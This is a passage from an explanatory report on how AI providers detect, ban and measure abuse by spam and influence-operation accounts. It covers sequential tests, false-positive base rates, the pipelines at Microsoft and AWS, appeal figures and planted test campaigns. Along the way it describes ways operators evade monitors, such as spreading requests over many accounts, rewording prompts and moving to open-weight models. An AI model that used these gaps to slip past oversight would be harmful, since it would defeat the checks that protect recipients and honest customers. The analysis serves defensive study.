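| From one account | 11.4 units | 90% |
| From 100 accounts, judged separately | 0.11 units | 0.011% |
| From 100 accounts, judged as one group | 11.4 units | 90% |

When the company judges the accounts separately, each looks barely more suspicious than a random customer, and the operator could send about 57,000 requests before the accounts typically reached 90%. Linking the accounts recovers the lost evidence because the company can count all their requests together. The last row uses the same assumed rate of abuse for linked groups as for single accounts, one in 10,000. The real rate for linked groups may well be higher, since few honest customers have 100 accounts.

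Linking accounts wrongly can hide a campaign as well as implicate honest customers. If 50 of the linked accounts belong to honest strangers who send as many requests as the spammer's accounts, their negative evidence cancels out the positive evidence from the spammer's accounts, and the total stays near zero. Before banning a suspicious group, the company should also check each account in it.

### Wald's sequential test

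The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s for evidence that arrives one piece at a time. The user chooses a false positive rate and a miss rate (the share of abusive accounts that the test wrongly clears), and these set two thresholds:

flag the account when its total reaches ln((1 − miss rate) ÷ false positive rate)

clear the account when its total falls to ln(miss rate ÷ (1 − false positive rate))

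Between the two, the test continues with the next request. No other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

If both error rates are 1%, the thresholds are 4.6 and −4.6, and the spammer's account in the example would reach the upper one after about 225 requests instead of 570, because these thresholds don't depend on how rare spammers are. With one spammer per 10,000 accounts, a 1% false positive rate means flagging about 100 honest customers for every spammer. For 90% of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 90,000, which raises the upper threshold to 11.4, the same figure as before.

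The lower threshold keeps an account from building up too much credit. When the total falls to −4.6, the account is cleared and the total restarts from zero. Without this reset, an honest account would have a total of about −20 after 1,000 ordinary requests, and a thief who stole its key could send some 1,570 requests before the total reached 11.4. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. A business that sends 1,000 requests a day would complete four or five tests daily. At a 1% false positive rate per test, it would be wrongly flagged about every three weeks, but at a rate of 1 in 90,000, this would happen about once in 55 years.

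Network security researchers used the test long before language models were common. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied it to catch attackers who probe random internet addresses for vulnerable computers. They wanted to respond quickly without flagging harmless machines.

The closest precedent for spam is SPOT, a system for finding hacked computers that send junk mail. Duan, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Spam Zombies by Monitoring Outgoing Messages*, tested it on two months of email from Florida State University in 2005. An ordinary spam filter labelled each message, and SPOT kept a running total for each computer's address. They assumed that the filter would label 90% of a hacked computer's messages as spam and 20% of a normal computer's. A message labelled as spam therefore added 1.50 units and any other message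 subtracted 2.08. With both error rates set at 1%, four spam messages in a row were enough for a flag. (The researchers report that three were enough in most cases, but by these settings three come to 4.51, just short of the threshold.)

SPOT flagged 132 of the 440 addresses on the campus network. The researchers confirmed 110 of them because those addresses had also sent a virus, and accepted another 16 because more than 98% of their messages were spam. The second check is partly circular, since SPOT had used the same spam labels. SPOT cleared seven addresses that had sent a virus.

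On these figures, about 95% of the flags were right, but nearly a third of the computers had been hacked. If the other six flags were wrong, the false positive rate was about 2%. If the error rates stayed the same but only one account in 10,000 were abusive, only about one flag in 200 would be right.

### Counting the same clue many times

Both of SPOT's error rates were higher than the 1% its users had chosen. Duan and colleagues suggest this was partly because the test assumes that messages are independent. But spammers often send a batch of messages made from one template, so the tenth message adds little evidence beyond the first.

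The same assumption could lead an AI company to accuse honest customers. In the example, half of an honest marketer's requests were for messages to strangers. Suppose instead that half of all honest marketers write only to strangers and the other half never do. The average is still 50%, but every request from the first half adds 0.18 units, so these marketers reach 11.4 after 63 requests. The formula would then give a 90% probability of abuse for half of all honest marketers, based only on the fact that each of them kept doing the same job.

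Even a slight resemblance between requests makes a large difference. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that a set of similar ones is worth:

effective number = number of requests ÷ (1 + (number of requests − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between any two of an account's requests is only 0.01, 570 requests provide about as much evidence as 85 independent ones, and no number of requests can provide more evidence than 100 independent ones. At 0.02 units per independent request, the total could never exceed 2 units, so the account would never reach the threshold however long the company watched it.

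A company can reduce this problem by counting near-identical requests as one and looking for other kinds of evidence, such as a payment card that a banned account has used. It can also set its threshold by running the monitor on the complete histories of accounts that its staff have checked and found honest. The company can then see whether the monitor flags too many agencies that repeat one template before it accuses anyone. Brown and colleagues had their online monitor discard exact duplicates partly because ambiguous examples could stay in a group's memory for too long and cause many false alarms.

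Much of the harm of spam comes from the number of messages, but messages after the first few add hardly any evidence about whether the sender is honest.

### Nine hundred right and ten thousand wrong

Suppose that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and that its monitor catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones:

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
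|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999,000 | 9,999 | 9,989,001 |

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts are abusive. If the company banned all of them automatically, it would cut off 11 honest customers for every spammer.

As with single requests, catching more of the abuse does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. Catching every abusive account would raise that share only to 9%, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the same problem limits programs that look for hackers in computer logs.

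False alarms also affect the people who have to respond to them. Axelsson inferred from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills that most would lose all faith in a system whose alarms were wrong half the time. There were no such experiments with computer security staff. But in the example above, 92% of the alarms are wrong, and reviewers who have cleared ten honest accounts in a row may well clear the eleventh without looking properly.

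A company that ignored weak signals would miss most campaigns of the kind discussed here. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to both acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Each day of waiting would have let AkiraBot send about 1,000 more messages per key, which is probably acceptable if it prevents a wrongful ban.

### Several stages of review

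A company can use a cheap monitor on every account and save slower, more accurate checks for the few that it flags. Suppose that a stronger model reads each flagged account's history, keeping 90% of the abusive accounts and 5% of the honest ones. Human reviewers then examine the rest and confirm 95% of the abusive accounts and 2% of the honest ones:

| After | Abusive accounts left | Honest accounts left | Share that are abusive |
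|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Stronger model | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Human review | 770 | 10 | 99% |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate why companies use several stages. If each human review takes 15 minutes, checking 1,310 accounts takes about 330 hours, while checking all 10,899 from the first stage would take over 2,700. However, the company catches 77% of the abusive accounts instead of 90%.

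The calculation also assumes that the later stages correct most of the first one's mistakes. If the stronger model reads the same sales messages and is misled by the same template, it might leave half of the honest accounts flagged. The reviewers would then have 5,810 accounts to check, and at the same 2% error rate they would ban 100 honest customers instead of ten. Karne found that different monitors tend to miss the same requests, so this is a realistic concern. A later stage is more useful if it uses new evidence, such as payment records or complaints from recipients.

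### How Microsoft and Amazon combine signals

Microsoft describes a staged process for detecting misuse of OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service. Classifiers first rate the severity of any harmful content in the requests and answers. A second system then scores each customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the frequency and severity of that content, and with signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Another model may then review a sample of the flagged material. If that model isn't confident enough, or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the material and confirm or correct the result.

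When Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails the customer. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, with exceptions for severe or repeated abuse. This chance to respond is valuable to a business whose own users caused the problem. But people mainly review cases the model can't classify with confidence. If the model wrongly flags a marketing agency with high confidence, a person may not review the case until the agency replies to the email.

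Customers with very sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review. Microsoft may still check their requests automatically as they arrive, and may limit their access if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse. It may also ask them to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits. Without that review, these customers may be more exposed to mistakes by the automated checks.

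Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the data it keeps depends on the model:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for up to 30 days | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models | Only traffic that a classifier has flagged | Not mentioned |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, with a temporary exemption for some businesses until the end of 2026 | Possible for flagged traffic |

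AWS would therefore probably have no messages to add up if a campaign of friendly sales messages used an OpenAI model, but up to a month of them if it used the Fable models.

If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask how they use the service, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. An honest business that ignores the email could lose access, while a spammer could reply that it runs a marketing agency. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes a fully automated process, in which no person sees the text, for some models that customers build from Amazon's Nova family.

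Neither cloud company shares the conversations with the model's developer. If an operator split a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Anthropic would therefore each have only part of the evidence.

Both systems rely heavily on classifiers for harmful content. Based on Microsoft's description, an account that sent 100,000 polite advertisements might score lower than the account of a novelist who wrote a few violent scenes. Neither company publishes its threshold or its false positive rate, so outsiders can't check whether this happens.

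OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar mixture of classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human review.

### Judging customers by their own past

The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, found that safety filters often blocked news about discrimination and minority groups. Its *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety* argues that AI companies should instead learn each customer's "pattern of life" and look for departures from it.

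In one example, filters flag 10% of a newsroom's output because the newsroom covers sensitive subjects. In another, they flag 2% of a customer-service app's output. A single alarm threshold of 5% would flag the newsroom every day but miss a doubling of the app's rate to 4%. If the AI company compared each customer's rate with that customer's past rate, it would leave the newsroom alone and investigate the app.

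A sudden rise may still have an innocent cause. Customers using a power company's app might be furious about a blackout, or a newsroom might be covering an execution. The GDELT Project therefore suggests human review when the newsroom's rate changes suddenly. This seems right, since cutting off a power company's customer service during a blackout would do far more harm than a few rude messages.

This method, like an alarm based on an account's usual volume, is suited to detecting stolen keys. It is much weaker against an operator who has only ever used the account for spam. AkiraBot's requests followed one pattern for months, so new requests would have matched earlier ones. Axelsson also warned that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept bad behaviour as normal.

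The proposal partly deals with this by treating new customers more strictly until they have built a reputation. A company could also compare a new account with others in the same line of work. A marketing agency that writes to 400,000 businesses, never answers a reply and never edits a draft would look odd beside other agencies, even if its behavior had never changed.

### What ban and appeal figures reveal

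Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The newest figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 2024 figures come from *Platform Security* (2025), and those for early 2025 from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The remaining row comes from a later edition of that page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed, as a share of appeals | Reversed, as a share of bans |
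|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, corrected one large error, or become more willing to accept appeals. The published totals don't show which of these explanations is right.

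The figures also cover many kinds of conduct. Anthropic bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location as well as for breaking its usage policy. A traveller whose account was closed by mistake and a marketer mistaken for a spammer would each count as one reversal, so the error rate for spam detection can't be calculated from these figures.

Nor do they give a false positive rate for bans as a whole. That would be the number of honest accounts banned, divided by the number of honest accounts on the service. The reversal rate is the number of successful appeals divided by the number of appeals, and two companies with very different error rates could report exactly the same one:

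| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accounts banned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest accounts among those banned | 40 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 400 | 400 |
| Bans reversed | 40 | 40 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0.004% | 0.2% |

Counting successful appeals can miss many wrongful bans, because some wrongly banned customers give up or move to a competitor instead of appealing. About 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 led to an appeal, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the other 11 million accounts belonged to honest people. The low rate would be less worrying if it came from operators with thousands of throwaway accounts who didn't bother to appeal, but an honest person who used Claude twice a month may not bother either.

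Reviewers can also decide appeals wrongly. A spammer may have a convincing story, and a real agency may be unable to prove that its recipients wanted to hear from it. Appeals take little effort to send, so an operator could appeal every ban and lower the reversal rate without changing how many honest people are banned. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. That might discourage mass appeals, but it might also discourage nervous customers with a good case.

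Figures from social networks show how much the reversal rate depends on procedure. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. In its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, more than three-quarters of its decisions went against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But users won some of those cases only because the platform had not sent the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms still fail to provide the necessary content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. The figure therefore does not show that three-quarters of all suspensions are mistakes, and it is not comparable with Anthropic's 10.6%.

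A company could get a much better estimate of how many of its bans are wrong by taking a random sample of them, whether or not anyone had appealed, and asking experienced reviewers to judge the accounts again without seeing the first decision. If they found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, about 2% of bans would be wrong. At that rate, about 230,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months would be wrong, more than five times the number of accounts restored.

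## Stopping the operator and checking that it worked

Once reviewers confirm that an account is part of a campaign, the company can ban it, but a ban warns the operator and may end the investigation before anyone knows how large the campaign is.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the account down | Reduces the harm and is easy to undo | The campaign continues |
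| Require identification | Gives an honest customer a way to clear up a mistake | An operator can use someone else's documents |
| Ban the account | Stops its requests immediately | The operator may have others |
| Ban the whole linked group | Removes the spare accounts too | A false link cuts off an honest customer |
| Warn platforms and other AI companies | Reaches parts of the campaign that the company can't see | A mistaken accusation spreads |
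| Go to court | Can force other companies to hand over records or close websites | Takes time and money, and the operator may be out of reach |

Slowing an account or asking for identification makes sense while the company still has doubts. Once it is sure, banning a single account may achieve little. The fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, so losing one would have reduced its capacity by about 3%.

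Warnings to other companies are most useful when a campaign depends on services that the AI company doesn't control. If Anthropic had only banned the dating-app studio, the studio could have connected its apps to another model. Anthropic also warned the AI companies whose models the studio used for other tasks, and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded app store review. If the stores removed the apps, the studio would lose its customers whichever model it used.

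A lawsuit is most promising against a business with a name, an address and clients, such as the French agency behind the 70 fake news sites. Google's case against the Outsider Enterprise is harder because the network is based in China, though a court order could still help Google close the network's websites. Suing a government's own propagandists would probably achieve very little.

### When to wait before a ban

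OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with some AI-generated social media posts. According to OpenAI, these led its investigators to a much broader operation, with a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. If OpenAI had banned the accounts early, the website would have stayed up, and OpenAI might have had no reason to look for it.

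Some evidence appears only if the accounts stay open. The people behind Sneer Review, the network that generated 220 comments for one TikTok video, also had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work. The review described their timeline, the platforms they targeted and how they maintained their fake accounts. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the review. If OpenAI had banned the accounts after the first batch of comments, it might never have seen the review.

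How much harm a delay allows depends on how much the campaign does each day. Another week of AkiraBot would have meant up to 21,000 more advertisements. The dating apps sent about 1.2 million messages a week, including some to people who had disclosed a serious illness. A week's delay seems reasonable for AkiraBot but not for the apps. A company can also slow an account while it investigates. It should save the existing logs first, because the oldest requests may otherwise disappear after 30 days.

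### How the campaigns first came to light

Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report:

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Breakout Scale category |
|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Own investigation | 3 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Own investigation | 3 |
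| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Own investigation | 3 |
| French agency's fake news sites | Own investigation | 2 |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Own detection systems | 2 |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Own investigation | 2 |
| Political tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Russian state media | Own detection systems | Not graded |

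Anthropic found seven of the nine operations itself, but it learned of the one with the highest grade from an outside tip. In that operation, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily content for the station Radio Lengo Songo, with instructions to support Russia and criticise France. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group, reported that Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017.

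Most of this content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. The outside investigators knew who had paid for the station, which nobody could have learned from a news script. Their tip prompted Anthropic's internal review and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then linked the operator, whom it calls GTG-04001, to Politology, an influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service is believed to control.

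Two tips are too few to show that Anthropic's own methods miss the most effective operations, especially since the other tip concerned the lowest-graded operation. But the radio case is a good reason to doubt that every campaign a company misses is too small to matter.

OpenAI has needed outside help too. SentinelOne brought it the AkiraBot case. According to OpenAI, a lead from Meta prompted the investigation that found the source of the Godsin articles. Another lead from Meta exposed "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that argued both sides of American political disputes.

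Internal detection can also find what outsiders have missed. NPR notes that OpenAI's October findings provided information about influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

Each tip about an active campaign that a company hadn't noticed is a known miss. With enough tips, the company could estimate its recall:

recall ≈ campaigns reported by outsiders that the company had already caught ÷ all campaigns reported by outsiders

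If outsiders reported ten campaigns and the company had already caught six of them, its recall would be about 60%. If it had caught 30 campaigns altogether, the total number would probably be about 50. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

The method assumes that outsiders and the company find campaigns independently. Both probably find careless operators more easily, so the true recall would be lower than 60%. The calculation also needs the number of tips about campaigns that the company had already stopped. Case studies like Anthropic's don't include that number, because they mention only tips that started an investigation.

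### Operators who came back

In August 2024, OpenAI banned a probably Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. By June 2025, OpenAI had caught the operators using ChatGPT again. They asked in Persian for batches of about a dozen tweets in English or Spanish, on subjects such as Scottish independence, Irish reunification and the rights of Latinos in the United States. Accounts on X then posted the tweets while posing as residents of the countries concerned.

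The original operation had also produced material for Instagram and websites, while the new one's tweets appeared only on X and attracted few views. This may mean the ban did lasting damage, but OpenAI also thinks the operators were trying harder to keep different parts of their work separate, so they may have produced other material through accounts or models that OpenAI hadn't connected to them. They still made mistakes, such as when an account that usually posted in English about Scotland suddenly switched to Spanish.

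The marketing company behind High Five tried several times to return after its ban, and Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. The Kenyan operator was using Claude around the time OpenAI caught the same operator returning to ChatGPT. A company can count only the returns it recognises, so an operator who comes back unnoticed looks the same in its records as one who has given up.

Publishing details of a campaign may help its operators improve. In 2022, Meta reported that the people who later ran Uncle Spam usually posted during working hours in China, twelve hours ahead of American time. By 2025 they were asking ChatGPT for the best times to reach their audience, and OpenAI suggests this may have been a response to Meta's report. A company could instead share such clues privately with platforms, but that would make its conclusions harder for independent researchers to check.

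Even a temporary ban reduces output. If an operator needs three days to return and the company takes seven to catch the new accounts, the operator loses 30% of its working time. The three-day gap could ruin a campaign about this week's news, but it would only delay one like AkiraBot's, which could target the same candle shop next week.

### Several models, or one that nobody monitors

Many operators don't depend on a single AI company. The dating-app studio used Claude for its automated conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies for its gig workers, and a third to make profile pictures. The author of the Godsin articles used Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described running DeepSeek and Qwen on the operation's own machines. These are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without a provider being able to monitor or ban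 the user.

Enforcement can push operators towards such models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some actors moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused them too much friction. Mali's government, for example, ended up running a surveillance platform locally with other models. A consultant had already used Claude to build the software, and a ban could not undo that work.

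Mali's platform is much more complicated than a spam campaign, and Olejnik's tests suggest that small models are already good enough to write political messages. A spammer or propagandist should therefore find it even easier to switch models.

It is hard to tell whether losing access to a model weakens a campaign. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the operation against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead with a hashtag in unnatural Japanese, which they later seem to have corrected. OpenAI found no YouTube video from the operation with more than four views, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. ChatGPT might have improved the hashtag, but many campaigns that used ChatGPT also reached almost nobody, so the low view counts are poor evidence that the refusal helped.

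Some campaigns hardly depend on a model. For example, the local employees who did the research for Russia's fake research centre in Latin America could have kept working after OpenAI banned the Russians' accounts.

Driving operators away also deprives investigators of information. In a job-fraud scheme resembling known North Korean ones, the fraudsters used ChatGPT at every stage, from writing CVs to answering interview questions. OpenAI pointed out that this exposed more of their work and gave OpenAI more to share with other companies. An operator who runs a model locally leaves an AI company no such records. This is a reason to learn as much as possible before a ban, but it doesn't justify supplying a scam indefinitely to watch it.

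### What monitoring adds to an operator's costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much monitoring can cost a propagandist. Based on job advertisements and press reports, mostly about Russian operations, Musser assumed that people write 5 to 25 posts an hour and earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, which averages 44 cents a post. If a model writes the posts, people only have to review them, which Musser assumed they could do two to ten times as fast as writing them. Producing and reviewing one output then costs about 10 cents on average, including only about one cent to run the model.

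Since reviewers reject some of the outputs:

cost per usable post = cost of producing and reviewing one output ÷ share of outputs that are usable

Suppose that 75% of the outputs from an AI company's monitored model are usable, and that an open-weight model is 90% as good, with 67.5% usable:

| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 44 cents | $4,400,000 |
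| Open-weight model | 14.8 cents | $1,480,000 |
| Monitored model, with no bans | 13.3 cents | $1,330,000 |

Musser treats each ban as an added cost, averaging $6.84, because a worker has to spend between half an hour and two hours getting a new account. If the only alternative were to pay writers, bans could add about $3.1 million to the cost of the campaign before the operator gave up on the model. With an open-weight model available, the operator would switch once bans had added about $150,000. Musser's own estimate of this limit, for an open-weight model 90% as good, is under $250,000. In this example, the AI company would have to ban an account about once every 600 outputs to make switching worthwhile.

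Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for a case in which 70% of the open-weight model's outputs are usable, compared with 75% of the monitored model's. This looks like a mistake, because Musser's formula gives about $95,000. The two models are also closer in quality than in the example above, so switching should cost the operator less than it does there.

AkiraBot's operator had little reason to switch models. Musser found that monitoring makes hardly any difference if the model's provider detects fewer than one output in 1,000, and OpenAI cut AkiraBot off only after it had targeted about 420,000 websites.

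Two of Musser's assumptions have become less accurate since 2023. Open-weight models have improved, so operators lose less quality by switching to them. Some operators have also stopped reviewing every post. The program in Bangladesh, for example, ran with minimal human oversight. If nobody reviews the posts and each output costs an illustrative 0.1 cents, the same difference in quality is worth only about $1,500 over 10 million posts. The operator would save money by switching if the AI company banned an account more than about once every 60,000 outputs. Even weak monitoring could then push the operator to switch while barely affecting the campaign.

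An open-weight model takes some work to set up. Musser estimated that spending $600 to adapt one would pay off after roughly 130,000 outputs, if the provider of the monitored alternative detected one output in 1,000. Smaller campaigns may therefore stay with ChatGPT or Claude. Musser also suspected that propagandists would often choose the most convenient tool even if it cost more. The many recent cases on ChatGPT and Claude are consistent with this, but AI companies can't count the operators who have left.

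Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, and maintaining a network of fake accounts can cost more. If an AI company's warning helps X remove 1,000 established accounts, the operator has to pay to replace them, even after switching to another language model. Sharing information with platforms may therefore raise an operator's costs more than another ban by the AI company would.

### Measures that can improve while the harm continues

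The number of accounts banned is easy to publish, but it depends on how many accounts each operator uses. The French agency needed only one Claude account for all its sites, while Moonshot's network had 5,380. If a company banned both, the agency would account for only one of the 5,381 bans it reported.

Average time to detection leaves out every campaign that a company never finds, so it can rise when detection improves. Suppose a company has caught ten campaigns after ten days each. If better monitoring then uncovers one that has been running for a year, the average rises to 42 days.

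Estimates of messages prevented depend on what the operator would have done next. A company that bans an account sending 1,000 messages a day could claim to have prevented 365,000 over the following year, but if the operator returns after three days and sends at the same rate, the ban prevented only 3,000.

Cost per message is a better measure of pressure on the operator, but outsiders rarely know it, and even a large percentage increase may have no effect on the operator. If AkiraBot's cost had doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 cents a message, 420,000 messages would have cost an extra $420, which is what 14 customers paid in a month.

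Harm to recipients matters most and is the hardest to measure. For spam, a company could ask website owners how many unwanted messages they receive and how much time these take up. For scams, it could look at reported losses, although many victims never report them. For influence campaigns, even the basic effect is uncertain. DiResta accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says questions remain about whether they change public opinion.

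Any of these harms could also fall for another reason, such as the end of an election or a platform's own removals. To isolate the effect of its response, an AI company could randomly assign newly confirmed, low-harm spam campaigns to either an immediate ban or a week of slower service followed by a ban. It could then compare how many messages from each group reached recipients over the next three months, including messages from accounts it later linked to the same operators.

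### Planting campaigns to measure recall

Case studies can't show what share of campaigns a company catches, because a company that caught nine campaigns out of ten could publish the same nine case studies as one that caught nine out of 900. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

An AI company could measure its recall by allowing an outside team to run test campaigns on its live service. The team would open accounts as ordinary customers do and generate sales messages, reviews or political comments, but send them only to websites and inboxes that it controls. The company would tell a few executives, who could stop the test, but not the staff who review accounts, because knowing might make them look harder than usual.

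The test campaigns should vary as real ones do. Some could copy AkiraBot and repeat one instruction thousands of times from two keys. Others could spread 500 requests over 100 accounts, reword every prompt, or ask for only seven tweets. The results would show which kinds of campaign the company misses, which is more useful than an overall detection rate.

If the company caught 30 of 60 planted campaigns, its recall on them would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The team should also record how many messages each campaign generated before detection and how many of its accounts survived the ban.

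The result would apply only to campaigns like the planted ones. Researchers with genuine payment cards might be harder to catch than criminals using stolen ones, or easier if the researchers lacked the criminals' experience. Former platform investigators could help make the campaigns realistic, and the company could compare the planted accounts with accounts from real cases.

The test should include honest customers too, because a company could catch all 60 campaigns by banning everyone who writes sales messages. A few dozen volunteer marketing agencies would be enough to show whether the monitor wrongly flags a large share of such customers. Measuring an error rate as low as 0.1% would take thousands of honest accounts, so the company would also need to recheck a random sample of its real bans.

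After each ban, the outside team should try to return with new accounts, as the operators of STORM-2035 and High Five did. The company would then learn how long its bans keep out a determined operator.
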